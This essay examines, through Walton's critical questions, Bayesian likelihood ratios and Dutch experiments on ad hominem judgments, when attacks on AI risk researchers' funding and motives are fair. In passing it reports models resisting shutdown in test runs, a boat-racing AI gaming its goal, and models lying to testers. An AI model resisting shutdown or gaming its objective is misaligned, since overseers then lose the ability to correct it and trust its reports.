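### Walton's questions about bias

Walton started from the authority argument, in which an expert asserts something within her field and we conclude that it is plausibly true. He considered such arguments reasonable but provisional, and attached critical questions to them. Godden and Walton (2006) list six in *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*: how credible the expert is, whether the claim falls within her field, what exactly she said, whether she is personally trustworthy, whether other experts agree with her, and what evidence she has. Under trustworthiness, they ask separately whether she is biased, honest and conscientious, so an honest and careful researcher can still be biased.

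According to Godden and Walton, a critic needs no evidence to ask any of these questions. Asking one shifts the burden of proof back to whoever relies on the expert, and the argument fails until that person gives a satisfactory answer. For bias this seems too generous to the critic, who can easily ask whether someone is biased and then keep raising new questions. Walton (2014) recognises this problem in *On a Razor's Edge*, where he observes that some critical questions defeat an argument as soon as someone asks them, while others do so only if the critic backs them with evidence. He describes a computer program, Carneades, that assigns the burden of proof separately for each question.

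It would be sensible to expect AI risk researchers to say who pays them whenever anyone asks, since they know the answer and can give it in one sentence. A critic who says the money changed their findings should have to support that claim.

Even a well-supported charge of bias doesn't show that a claim is false. Walton borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an object looks red and the observer then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The observer loses a reason to think the object is red but gains no reason to think it is any other colour. For Walton, distrust of an expert likewise undercuts the argument that rests on her word but doesn't rebut her claim. If her institute's funding depends on donors' fears, we may have to set her word aside, but we would still need evidence about AI to conclude that she is wrong.

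Many attackers go further than this. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, would ask them whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether they conclude that the argument deserves less weight or that it is false. In one of his examples, a parent who smokes warns her child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child replies, "You smoke yourself." Walton thinks the child has a good point if he is questioning the parent's sincerity, but commits a fallacy if he is dismissing her argument as worthless, because she might be able to show him evidence of diseased lungs. The same distinction applies to someone who tells an Anthropic employee that she can't really believe AI is dangerous if she helps to build it.

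In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) call attacks on motives the bias type of ad hominem, and keep "circumstantial" for charges of inconsistency. They imagine a politician who argues in a panel debate in 1990 that it may take force to uphold the United Nations resolutions on Kuwait. His opponent might say that he is following the party line, that his view will win him votes, or that he has just bought a huge number of shares in an arms company. Krabbe and Walton think these remarks threaten the debate less than the charge that a member of his party can never assess the matter objectively. He could answer the point about the shares, for instance by showing that he held the same view before he bought them, but any answer to the charge about party members would itself come from a party member.

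This last tactic is called "poisoning the well", and critics of AI safety use it when they say that nobody in the movement can judge AI fairly. Walton and Garssen disagree about how to treat such attacks. Garssen holds that a critical question about a self-declared authority belongs to the argumentation stage and so can't violate the freedom rule. In *Poisoning the Well*, Walton (2006) places the tactic in that same stage but condemns it for improperly shutting down an opponent's capacity to argue. Pragma-dialecticians could perhaps condemn it under another of their rules, but Walton's description is more natural. A researcher who appeals to her own expertise has invited questions about it, but she hasn't agreed that no answer will count.

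### How much should a motive change our beliefs?

A listener can know that a charge of bias is legitimate without knowing how much weight to give it. Hahn, Harris and Corner object in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments don't address the reliability of the source. That is a little unfair to Walton, though he doesn't quantify it either.

Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, compare two replies to a politician who moralises about the family. One critic objects that he was once seen arguing with his wife, and another that he cheats on her. Both attack his character and could do so at the same stage of the same debate, but the charge of adultery is obviously more convincing. Oaksford and Hahn conclude that the difference must lie in the content of the charge. They measure it with Bayes' theorem,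 a rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

On their account, a warning is a piece of evidence, and its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that she would give it if the danger were not. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

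Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some danger from AI is real, or odds of 1 to 4. An impartial researcher has a 0.8 probability of warning about the danger if it is real and, because researchers make mistakes, a 0.2 probability if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so her warning raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 percent.

Suppose the researcher's income depends on fear of AI, and she would warn 60 percent of the time even if there were no danger. The ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, and her warning raises the listener's belief only to 25 percent. If she would warn whether or not there was danger, the ratio is 1 and the listener's belief stays at 20 percent.

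The arithmetic is easier to follow with whole numbers. Imagine 100 alleged dangers, of which 20 are real. All the figures are invented.

| Speaker | Real dangers she warns of (out of 20) | Unreal dangers she warns of (out of 80) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a danger she warns of is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 16 | 16 | 4 | 50% |
| Biased towards warning | 16 | 48 | 1.33 | 25% |
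| Warns whatever the facts | 20 | 80 | 1 | 20% |
| Loses something by warning | 12 | 4 | 12 | 75% |

A speaker's bias can make a warning worthless, but it can't make the danger less likely than it was before the warning. A listener who went from 20 to 50 percent on hearing the warning, and then learns that the speaker warns of everything, should go back to 20 percent. Walton's undercutting doubt has the same result. To justify a lower figure, a critic would have to show that the speaker is more likely to warn when a danger is unreal than when it is real. Oaksford and Hahn mention a liar, whose word makes the opposite of what he says more likely. Critics of AI risk researchers don't usually accuse them of this, and money, status and a wish for regulation are all reasons to warn whether or not the danger exists.

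If the listener believed 20 percent at the start only because the same institute had been warning him for years, evidence of its bias undermines that figure too. He should go back to what he would think if he had never heard from the institute or from anyone who shares its motive for warning.

Oaksford and Hahn also show that an attack on a source matters most to people who know little about the subject. In one of their examples, a man has no idea whether to invest in a company, so he starts out 50 percent confident that he should. When its owner recommends it, his confidence rises to 99.5 percent if he trusts her completely. If he then learns that she is a sociopath and decides there is only an even chance that she is reliable, it falls to 75 percent. They compare him with a smoker who is already 80 percent sure that she should stop when her doctor, who smokes himself, tells her to. The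 same doubt about the doctor lowers her confidence only from 99.9 to 92 percent. Most people are in the investor's position on AI, because few know enough about how AI models behave to form a view without relying on someone.

### Testing the accounts against each other

To test whether people reason this way, Oaksford and Hahn gave 32 psychology students 16 short dialogues adapted from van Eemeren and colleagues. In their version of the Ford dialogue, somebody listens to the man praise the car, and a friend then makes the objection to the listener. The students rated how convinced the listener should be after the objection and, in a second part, how convinced he had been before it. The average rating fell from 0.50 before the objection to 0.37 after it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks on motives and charges of inconsistency worked about as well as a reply that broke no pragma-dialectical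 rule. Oaksford and Hahn take this as evidence against pragma-dialectics, though they say more experiments are needed.

The evidence is weak, because an experiment with 32 students and only one scenario for each kind of attack could easily have missed a modest difference. Van Eemeren and colleagues had also said that reasonable arguments need not be persuasive. And Garssen would probably deny that the dialogues contained any ad hominem fallacies, since he applies the term only to attacks on someone who takes part in the discussion. The man who praised Fords is absent, and the listener is relying on his word, so it is fair to question his knowledge of cars. Many conversations about AI have this form. If one viewer says that AI must be dangerous because Amodei thinks so, Garssen's account permits another to reply that Amodei has a company to promote.

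Other experiments support the Bayesian account as a description of how people judge such arguments. In *Because Hitler did it!*, Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) studied the argument that something is bad because Hitler was in favour of it. In three experiments, people's evaluations were sensitive to the probabilities that ought to matter, and the researchers could derive quantitative predictions from probabilities the participants had stated. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* reports another experiment, based on van Eemeren's dialogues, and concludes that pragma-dialectics can't explain how people changed their beliefs and that people are extremely sensitive to the relevance of evidence in everyday argument. But pragma-dialecticians aim to identify which moves help resolve a disagreement, and a move can change beliefs without doing that.

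The main practical problem with the Bayesian account is finding the numbers. Nobody knows whether a typical employee of an AI company would warn of an unreal danger 60 percent of the time or 25 percent. In the example above, that choice moves the listener's final belief from 25 to 44 percent, and each side will prefer the figure that suits it. Walton's deeper objection is that special circumstances can defeat an argument in ways that nobody could have predicted with probabilities. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme* (2022) tries to combine the two approaches by reconstructing Walton's questions from studies of what makes experts reliable, then linking them in a network of probabilities. That might work well for doctors or weather forecasters, whose past errors we can count, but nobody has a comparable record of predicting AI catastrophes.

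The freedom rule also covers a harm that the probabilities leave out. A critic might mention a researcher's salary so often that everyone stops considering her tests. Each mention could be true, and the first might justify trusting her slightly less, but the audience would end up knowing less about AI than before.

### Testimony and arguments that anyone can check

A speaker's motive affects how likely she is to make a claim, so it matters when listeners have to rely on her word. If they can check her premises and see that her conclusion follows, her motive is irrelevant.

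Some arguments about AI risk are of this kind. Others can reproduce Clark's example of the boat-racing AI, and they can reproduce a test of a publicly available model if the testers publish their instructions and transcripts. Another such argument is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. If that argument is wrong, the reason has to do with how AI systems work, no matter who makes it.

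Other claims rest almost entirely on the speaker's word. A company may describe how an unreleased model behaved, or say that a model helped its testers plan a biological attack but withhold the details for safety. A former employee may report what her colleagues say in private. Even when the secrecy is justified, outsiders can't check these claims, so it is fair to ask what might have influenced the speaker.

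Forecasts rest partly on reasons that other people can examine and partly on the forecaster's judgment. Hubinger puts the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent, but no calculation leads from his reasons to that figure. He had to use his judgment, and a motive could have affected it. The same is true of a sceptic who looks at similar evidence and says 0.1 percent.

The distinction also depends on the listener. People rarely have the time or access to look into things for themselves, which Oaksford and Hahn call the "finitary predicament." A programmer can rerun the shutdown tests over a weekend, but a retired schoolteacher has to take somebody's word for the result. That person needn't be the original researcher. If a team that considers AI risk absurd repeats the tests and also gets one in twenty, the schoolteacher can disregard the first institute's donors.

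A speaker's motives still matter somewhat when every premise is true and checkable, because the speaker chooses which premises to mention. The researcher might report genuine transcripts from four models that resisted shutdown and leave out six others that never did. Knowing about her donors gives a listener good reason to ask whether she tested other models, but not to disbelieve the transcripts. Hitchcock thinks most personal attacks recommend this kind of vigilance.

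### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Motives can also make a warning more credible. The last row of the table describes someone who loses by speaking, such as an employee who would have to resign first. She warns of only 12 out of 20 real dangers, but she will hardly ever give up her job over one that isn't real. If she warns with probability 0.6 when the danger is real and 0.05 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 12, and her warning raises the listener's belief from 20 to 75 percent.

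The figure of 0.05 assumes that the employee has good judgment as well as courage. A sacrifice is good evidence that people believe what they say, but sincere people can be wrong, and some have sold their houses because a preacher gave them a date for the end of the world. If the employee were easily alarmed and would resign over 30 percent of unreal dangers, the ratio would be 2, and the listener should put the probability that the danger is real at 33 percent. Hinton's departure from Google is better evidence than most resignations because he had helped to invent the methods he was warning about, so he was well placed to judge whether the danger was real.

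People disagree about whether a company's warning about its own product counts as a statement against its own interest. If a drug company announced that its best-selling pill damaged the liver, hardly anyone would call this advertising. With AI, the danger can also be the selling point. A model that can break into a bank's computers can probably also find their weaknesses, and the bank might pay for that. A company's warnings about how powerful its model is should therefore count for little more than a biased speaker's claims.

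A company's admission that its model lied to testers or ignored instructions comes closer to a warning against its own interest, because customers don't want a product that does this. This is especially true if the company delays a release as a result. Predictions that some future AI may be catastrophic are the hardest to assess. They don't single out anything the company sells today, and investors disagree about whether such talk attracts money or drives it away.

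Employees of AI companies face what Krabbe and Walton call the Houtlosser Dilemma. In their example, Wilma sits on the board of an American coal company and joins a discussion of acid rain. If she says that reports exaggerate the problem, her opponent can point to her board seat. If she says that the problem is serious, he can ask why she works for a company that causes it. An AI company's employee who warns about AI can likewise expect to be accused of advertising or hypocrisy, and one who reassures the public can expect to be accused of protecting sales.

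Krabbe and Walton think the attack gives Wilma a burden of proof, and that her opponents must let her stay in the discussion and meet it. The Bayesian account adds a reason to be suspicious of critics who dismiss both her warnings and her reassurances. These critics are assuming that what she says has no connection with the facts, which is a much stronger claim than that she has an interest in the matter.

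Insiders also know more than outsiders. In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander points out how easily people switch between trusting the most affected party less, because he is biased, and trusting him more, because he understands the situation. Alexander sees no clear principle for choosing and expects most people to pick whichever view helps their side. The likelihood ratio is at least a partial guide, because knowledge and interest affect it differently. Knowledge helps an employee tell real dangers from unreal ones, while an interest in frightening people makes her readier to warn of both. Knowing only that the speaker is an insider doesn't show how strong each effect is, so a listener has to estimate both.

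### Who chooses to study AI risk

The best reason to discount what AI risk researchers think is selection, which can bias a field even if everyone in it is honest. People who worry about AI are more likely than others to make a career of studying its dangers, so we learn little from the fact that most of those who do so are worried, just as we learn little about homeopathy from the fact that most homeopaths believe in it. Suppose that 1,000 students hear the arguments for AI risk, and the 50 who find them convincing become the field. A survey of the field would show unanimous concern, but it would show the same if the arguments were bad and had convinced only five students.

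Donors who fear AI will pay for tests that look for dangerous behaviour, which influences what the field finds. If 20 teams each look for a different kind of misbehaviour and one of them finds it, that team will probably get the headlines and the next grant. The published research will then make AI look worse than it is, even if every result is accurate. Evidence that the researchers are sincere doesn't rule out this bias. Nor does a resignation, because the people most convinced of the danger are also the most likely to resign over it.

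Selection can also make the number of warnings misleading. The strengths of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so ten independent warnings from speakers like the biased one in the table would raise the listener's belief from 20 percent to about 82 percent. But if the ten speakers read the same books when they were students and now depend on the same two donors, they may all be warning for the same reason. Their warnings would then count for little more than one, and the listener's belief should stay near 25 percent.

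AI risk researchers can reply that every field attracts people who think its subject matters. Nobody dismisses volcanologists for having already been interested in eruptions, so self-selection alone can't discredit a field. However, outsiders can check volcanologists' forecasts against eruptions. Tests of present-day models give AI risk researchers some record of this kind, but they have none for the catastrophes that worry them most.

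Safety researchers can also reply that the sceptics are self-selected. Someone who thinks the dangers of AI are imaginary is unlikely to spend ten years studying them and may well build AI systems or invest in them instead. This is a fair answer to anyone who cites the industry's confidence against the researchers' worries. It leaves both groups' opinions as weak evidence.

It would be better to look at the opinions of people who took up AI for other reasons, before anyone paid them to worry about its risks. Hinton is one, and so is Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI. Unfortunately, journalists prefer to cover famous people who have changed their minds over distinguished professors who still see no danger. Only a survey of randomly chosen AI researchers could correct for this, and it would have to account for the likelihood that worried researchers respond more often.

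Researchers reply that people may have joined the field because the arguments are good. If 50 students in 1,000 would find the case convincing when the danger is real, but only five when it isn't, then the number who join is evidence of danger, even though their agreement with one another isn't. But nobody knows how many people would have joined if the danger weren't real. People also join because the field is fashionable, pays well and employs clever people, and all of these attractions have increased as the field has grown.

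None of this affects the arguments that outsiders can check. Funders' choices do affect which tests are available to check, but funders could counter this by paying sceptics to repeat the most alarming experiments and by announcing every test before it begins, so that readers can count the ones that found nothing.

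## Do listeners think attacks on motives are fair?

People with no training in argumentation seem undecided about attacks on motives. On average, they find them much fairer than insults but less fair than replies that address the subject. The evidence comes mainly from Dutch schools, where van Eemeren and colleagues spent more than ten years asking pupils to rate short invented dialogues. *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2009) brings these experiments together.

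In the first one, 92 pupils, mostly aged 16 or 17, read 48 dialogues and rated the replies from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning neither reasonable nor unreasonable. The reply broke the freedom rule in 36 dialogues, 12 for each of the three variants of ad hominem, and broke no rule in the other 12. A third of the dialogues took place at home, a third in politics and a third in science.

In one circumstantial attack, someone recommends their father-in-law's dike company and is told, "Surely, it is no coincidence that you recommend this company". In a domestic example, a child tells Mum that her camera is useless and she should buy a new one, and she answers that the child wants the old one. In a scientific example, a researcher doubts that smoking causes cancer, and his opponent replies that everyone knows the tobacco industry sponsors his work.

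Replies that broke no rule could be just as personal. In one example, a speaker asks to borrow a car because he drives so well, and the other speaker points out that he has borrowed it twice and damaged it both times. The reply is unflattering, but it answers his claim that he drives well.

The pupils rated the fallacious replies 3.75 on average and the sound ones 5.29. Abusive attacks scored lowest, at 2.91, and tu quoque attacks scored highest, at 4.45. Circumstantial attacks scored 3.90, almost exactly the middle of the scale.

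In a later experiment, *The Disguised Ad Baculum Fallacy Empirically Investigated*, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2015) mainly studied threats, but they included personal attacks to check that their raters behaved like those in earlier experiments. The 93 pupils gave circumstantial attacks, which target motives, 4.33, slightly above the middle of the scale. They gave abusive attacks 2.74 and ordinary sound replies 5.17.

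Listeners would probably rate real accusations as less fair than these averages suggest. Pupils in the first experiment had instructions to assume that both speakers were telling the truth, so they took it as fact that the father-in-law owned the company. The audience of a dispute about AI has no such assurance. When Sacks said that METR was intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff, his listeners had to decide whether to believe him before they could decide whether the remark was fair.

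### Science and politics

The pupils were stricter about science. *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998) summarises their instructions, which described breakfast-table talk as informal, political debate as more formal and aimed at persuading others, and scientific discussion as aimed at resolving a disagreement and getting closer to the truth. Circumstantial attacks averaged 4.19 in politics but only 3.43 in science, a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. Van Eemeren and colleagues later treated science as a general exception to the tendency to accept attacks on motives as reasonable.

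The exception is less certain than it sounds, because each average in the first experiment comes from only four dialogues. Two repeats of it, one with other pupils and one with managers at a Dutch bank, gave somewhat different results for circumstantial attacks.

| Raters | At home | In politics | In science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 pupils (first experiment) | 4.08 | 4.19 | 3.43 |
| 47 other pupils | 3.37 | 4.21 | 3.89 |
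| 17 bank managers | 2.97 | 3.48 | 3.04 |

All three groups were more tolerant of attacks on motives in politics than in science. But the 47 pupils were least tolerant of them at home, and their average rating for science was barely below the midpoint of the scale.

The evidence from other countries is also mixed. Students in England, Germany and Indonesia rated translated and adapted dialogues, with no reliable difference between the settings. Spanish pupils were more lenient about personal attacks in politics than in science or at home. The English result matters most here because so much of the argument about AI takes place in English. With all three variants combined, the 60 English students rated personal attacks 4.41 in politics and 3.66 in science. That gap is as large as the Dutch one, but it was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

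If the setting matters, AI risk researchers would like their audiences to see the dispute as scientific. But their warnings usually belong to both science and politics. The researcher who tested AI models for shutdown attempts, for example, reports a scientific finding and then tells governments to act.

One of the Dutch experiments suggests that a researcher on a political talk show may gain little protection by reporting only test results and leaving out her recommendation. Van Eemeren and colleagues had noticed that 12 of their 16 scientific dialogues began with a factual claim, while most of the domestic ones began with advice. Pupils might therefore have been objecting to personal attacks made in response to facts, whatever the setting. To check this, the researchers wrote 72 new dialogues with equal numbers of facts, value judgments and recommendations in each setting, and divided them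 between two groups of pupils. The kind of claim made no measurable difference, but pupils who rated both politics and science still found personal attacks fairer in politics (3.95) than in science (3.31).

Most people hear about AI risk in places that resemble the political setting. Sacks made his accusations on X, on a podcast and on television, usually while arguing about laws. Describing a warning as "regulatory capture" also encourages people to treat it as a political tactic. I suspect most audiences judge such remarks by something close to the political standard, under which the pupils found an attack on motives neither fair nor unfair. But some listeners may hold critics of a scientist to scientific standards even on television. The experiments don't show which standard listeners would apply on their own, because the researchers told the pupils which kind of discussion they were reading.

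### Rudeness as a rival explanation

Abuse is the rudest of the three variants and got the lowest ratings, while tu quoque is usually the mildest and got the highest. The pupils may therefore have been rating politeness rather than fairness. If so, a critic could make an attack on AI risk researchers' motives acceptable simply by being polite.

Pupils might have objected to personal attacks only because they were rude, so the researchers made the sound replies rude too, with openings such as "Do you really want us to believe you?" If pupils had cared mainly about manners, they should also have been equally strict about politics and science, which are both formal settings, and more relaxed about home. Instead, they rated personal attacks 4.09 at home and 3.94 in politics, which is not a reliable difference, and 3.22 in science.

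The researchers also asked 24 pupils to explain some of their ratings in writing. *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* reports that only 170 of the 288 answers were clear enough to classify. Many of the others came from pupils who felt that something was wrong but couldn't say what. Of the 170, 86 percent concerned the quality of the argument, for example that a reply ignored the opinion and only mentioned the speaker's interests, and 11 percent concerned politeness. In Spain, a third of the classifiable explanations were about politeness. However, people are not very good at knowing why they dislike a remark, and they may prefer to give a rational-sounding reason.

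A better test compared personal attacks that break the freedom rule with equally rude ones that don't. In one legitimate attack, a speaker calls someone extremely untrustworthy and, when asked why, says he promised to keep a secret that the whole neighbourhood now knows. In an illegitimate one, a speaker who wants a second-hand car tells the other speaker that she can't judge because she knows nothing about cars. The 47 pupils rated direct legitimate attacks 5.08 on average and direct illegitimate ones 3.08. Rudeness can hardly explain this difference. The experiment included no legitimate attacks on motives, so it is better evidence about insults than about accusations of self-interest.

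In another experiment, 66 pupils rated how polite each reply was as well as how reasonable. Van Eemeren and colleagues then estimated statistically how reasonable the replies would have seemed if all had been equally polite. The difference between circumstantial attacks and sound replies accounted for 13 percent of the variation in reasonableness ratings before this adjustment and 5 percent after it, which was still statistically significant. For abusive attacks, the figure fell from 33 percent to 3 percent.

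The researchers conclude that the quality of the argument mattered more than politeness. Their figures make this doubtful, especially for abuse, where nearly the whole effect disappeared once they corrected for politeness. But the correction may go too far, since pupils who think a remark is unfair may call it impolite for that reason. It also used only 18 of the dialogues because of computing problems. Together, these tests suggest that listeners object to more than the rudeness of an attack on motives, but would object less if the critic were polite.

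### Whose side the listener is on

Most of the dialogues were deliberately on topics the pupils had no strong feelings about, such as cameras and dikes. People do have strong feelings about AI, at least if they follow the argument about it closely.

To test more controversial subjects, the researchers asked 97 pupils how much they cared about 100 topics and wrote dialogues about the 48 that mattered most to them. Another 85 pupils rated the replies. Three months later, the same pupils said how far they agreed with the opinions under attack. The more they agreed with an opinion, the less reasonable they had found the attack on the person who held it. The average correlation was −0.42, which is fairly strong for judgments made three months apart.

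One of the dialogues closely resembles an attack on an AI company. A politician says that bigger classes in primary schools do no harm, and his opponent replies that he has to say that because his party is planning major cuts in education. The 61 pupils who disagreed with the politician rated this reply 5.15 on average, nearly as high as the sound replies in the first experiment, while those who agreed with him rated it 3.50. An average near the middle of the scale can therefore come from two groups with opposite opinions.

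Even on these topics, the pupils rated fallacious replies lower than sound ones, at 3.96 against 4.82, so they were not simply favouring their own side. But the gap was little more than half as large as in the first experiment, and pupils who agreed with the person under attack also gave lower ratings to most of the sound replies.

An earlier study of 60 pupils had found no link between agreement and judgments of fairness. The researchers think this was because most of the pupils hardly cared about the topics, and a follow-up study supported that explanation. If the same is true of AI, people who have barely thought about the subject will judge a remark about a researcher's donors more or less on its merits, while people who already think the danger is imaginary will tend to find it fair and worried people will tend to find it outrageous. AI risk researchers and their critics are therefore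 badly placed to guess how such a remark sounds to anyone else.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

Nearly all of the raters were teenagers at school, and adults may be less forgiving. The bank managers, whose average age was 38, rated attacks on motives below the midpoint in every setting. In the first experiment, the older pupils, who were also on a more academic track, were slightly stricter about fallacies than the younger ones. If strictness keeps rising with age and education, the ratings of 3.90 and 4.33 overestimate how fair an attack on a researcher's motives would seem to adults such as legislators and their staff. But 17 employees of one bank are too few to show that it does.

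The dialogues were also much simpler than real disputes. The speakers had no names or reputations, and the researchers chose only clear cases of each fallacy. In most experiments, the dialogue ended with the attack, so the accused never got to answer. Sacks's listeners, by contrast, already had opinions about him and Anthropic, heard him repeat the accusation for months, and could read Amodei's replies. Any of these differences could make an attack seem more or less fair than it would in two lines on a questionnaire.

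The ratings measure approval rather than belief. The 66 pupils who rated politeness also rated how persuasive each reply was, but the researchers included that question only to hide what they were studying.

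## Do attacks pass more easily when worded as reasoned objections?

People judge an insult to someone's competence less harshly when it sounds like a fair question about expertise. The researchers who found this have not run the same test on remarks about a speaker's income. Careful wording also seems to help a critic's reputation more than the critic's case.

Critics who can foresee how a blatant attack will sound have good reason to choose their words. *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2011) describes an experiment in which people rated dialogues twice, once by their own standards and once by their guess at how others would judge them. Van Eemeren and colleagues conclude from this line of research that people expect others to share their standards of fair argument and think anyone who breaks those standards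 deserves reproach.

But personal attacks are very common, which is odd if nearly everyone disapproves of them and knows that others do too. In *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* (2012), van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels explain this by arguing that many attacks pass for legitimate criticism. They admit in a note to the 2015 reprint, though, that they have no quantitative data showing that listeners often miss personal attacks, only qualitative analyses of media debates. Some attackers may also not care what most people think. A critic whose followers already consider AI risk imaginary can be blunt, because they will probably think the attack is fair.

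### How the disguise works

Experts who ask to be believed because of their expertise must expect questions about it. In a disguised ad hominem, the critic questions the expertise of someone who has not appealed to it.

Lillo-Unglaube and colleagues reproduce an example from the experiments. The curator of a museum closed for renovation tells a journalist that it can reopen because the building is in excellent shape and perfectly safe. The journalist answers that a curator may know about art but doesn't know about the safety of buildings. The curator had given a reason for his opinion. He never said that his job qualified him to judge, but the journalist replies as if he had.

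In another dialogue, a divorce lawyer predicts that a criminal will get at least 12 years and adds, "As a lawyer I know these things." His friend points out that he doesn't practice criminal law and asks why she should believe him. Her reply is legitimate because he offered his profession as a reason and she is testing it.

The journalist and the friend say nearly the same thing. Garssen distinguishes such replies by their purpose. A critical question is meant to get the expert to give more reasons or withdraw the claim, whereas a fallacious attack is meant to stop him from having a say. Only someone who doubts a claim can ask its defender a critical question, but either of them can make a fallacious attack on the other. But listeners can't observe a critic's purpose, so they have to judge it largely by how the remark sounds.

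Listeners also tend to be charitable. *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (Van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) refers to a presumption of reasonableness, which means that people tend to assume that someone who gives reasons is arguing in good faith. When a remark could be either a fair question or an attempt to silence somebody, they are likely to choose the fair reading, and a critic who words the remark ambiguously is relying on that.

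The same thing can happen with funding. Suppose a television presenter introduces the researcher from the nonprofit institute as a leading authority on AI. The researcher says that the models tried to prevent their own shutdown in one run out of twenty, and that anyone can read the transcripts. A critic could respond in several ways.

| Version | What the researcher relies on | The critic's reply |
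|---|---|---|
| Open attack | Published transcripts | "You'd say anything to keep your donors frightened." |
| Disguised attack | Published transcripts | "You may know a lot about AI, but you can't be an impartial judge of it while frightened donors pay your salary." |
| Legitimate question | Her word "as an independent expert" | "You may know a lot about AI, but you can't be an impartial judge of it while frightened donors pay your salary." |
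| Insinuation | Published transcripts | "Some institutes do seem to find exactly what their donors are afraid of." |

The disguised attack and the legitimate question use identical words and differ only in what the researcher said beforehand. A viewer who tunes in halfway through, or sees a ten-second clip of the critic the next day, can't know what the researcher said.

The presenter's introduction also helps the critic. In the experiments, a line of context presented the first speaker as someone who knew the subject. A researcher may mention only her transcripts, but if she is captioned "AI expert", the critic can challenge an authority that someone else claimed for her. Fame may have the same effect. Garssen thinks that when Moszkowicz dismissed Kelder as a quizmaster, he exploited Kelder's reputation for posing as an authority on all sorts of things, although Kelder had claimed no knowledge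 of the law. Neither the interviewer nor other commentators objected, which Garssen takes as a sign that the remark succeeded, though they might simply have found it entertaining.

### What the experiments found

Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels ran two experiments on disguised attacks. Participants read short dialogues and rated the second speaker's reply on the usual seven-point scale. In both experiments, participants judged insults to the first speaker less unreasonable when the insults looked like critical questions about his authority than when they were openly abusive. Van Eemeren and colleagues later called this the mimetic effect, because the attack mimics a legitimate move. They report that ratings of the disguised attacks centred on 4, the middle of the scale, whereas open abuse usually scores about 3.

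The abstract of the original study compares disguised attacks with open ones. Lillo-Unglaube and colleagues instead write that participants judged the disguised attacks less unreasonable than attacks on speakers who had called themselves experts. But their article explains a few paragraphs earlier that replies to self-declared experts, such as the friend's answer to the divorce lawyer, were the legitimate ones. If the summary were right, people would object more to a fair question than to a fallacy.

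Disguises also work for other fallacies, such as threats. In one dialogue, a stage manager "advises" an actress to wear a costume she hates, since looking for another leading lady would be a nuisance. The 93 pupils in that experiment rated such disguised threats 4.39 on average, and open threats 2.81. The gap was smaller when 128 older students rated new dialogues (3.76 against 2.74). *For your own good* (2026) reports that a replication in China confirmed the original result.

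Some fallacies still seem unreasonable when disguised. In *And then you are left holding the baby!*, Van Eemeren and Garssen (2019) tested arguments that a claim must be true because it would be bad if it weren't, for example that the sun will never stop working because otherwise life on earth would become impossible. The 31 adult volunteers rated the open versions 2.10 for reasonableness and the disguised ones 3.13, which is still below the middle of the scale.

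Van Eemeren and colleagues interpret ratings near 4 as doubt, and suppose that people can get away with an attack if it appears modestly reasonable. That goes beyond their data, because participants were answering a questionnaire about strangers, and a critic gets away with an attack only if the other people in the conversation let it pass. In a conversation, someone who would rate a remark 4 on paper might well object to it, or might not notice it.

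The participants may also have been right to hesitate. The curator's reason for opening the museum was that the building is perfectly safe, but he gave no evidence, so the journalist had only his word to go on. The curator's ignorance of building safety is then a good reason to doubt him, whether or not he boasted of his expertise. The journalist's remark would be relevant on both Walton's account and the Bayesian one. On this reading, the journalist was questioning the curator's unspoken appeal to his own authority, rather than disguising a fallacy.

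This matters for AI because researchers rely on their own authority to very different degrees. Hubinger's estimate of the risk rests on his judgment, even if he never says "trust me", so a critic can ask what might have swayed him without misrepresenting his argument. A critic who responds to published transcripts in the same way is treating evidence as if it were an appeal to the researcher's authority. The experiments can't show whether listeners notice this difference, because they compared disguised attacks with open ones, not speakers who offered evidence with speakers who offered none.

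Politeness might also explain part of the mimetic effect. The journalist grants that the curator knows about art and says exactly what the curator lacks, while the man who praises his Ford is told only that he doesn't know the first thing about cars. Phrasing a threat as advice also makes it more polite. Garssen considers impoliteness ruled out as the main reason people condemn open abuse, but a milder tone could still raise an insult's ratings a little, even if nobody mistook it for a critical question.

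The experiments on disguised attacks also measured only fairness. Participants said how reasonable the journalist's reply was, not whether they now thought the museum unsafe. An attack disguised to sound fairer could do more damage, because listeners have less reason to discount it. The disguise could equally weaken the attack, because "you can't be an impartial judge" is a milder accusation than "you'd say anything".

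### From competence to motives

The disguised attacks in the 2012 experiments were on people's competence or character. No study in the series has tested disguised attacks on motives. The suggestion that such attacks would work the same way comes from Garssen's note about testing the impartiality of witnesses and experts in court.

There is some support for this. A critic can easily make an attack on motives look like a legitimate question about bias, since Walton lists bias among the things to ask about any expert. The mimetic effect has also appeared with fallacies as different as insults and threats, so it doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to questions about competence.

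But the comparison with a court may not apply to other settings. According to van Eemeren and Garssen, asking whether a witness is reliable is appropriate in a criminal trial but not in an academic debate. If listeners agree, a question about donors would seem out of place at a scientific conference, however courteously the critic put it. It would seem more natural before a parliamentary committee, which hears witnesses much as a court does. Van Eemeren and Garssen's rule is too strict as a description of science, though, because journals routinely require authors to declare their funding. But journals require this of every author, while a critic in a debate usually asks only the opponent.

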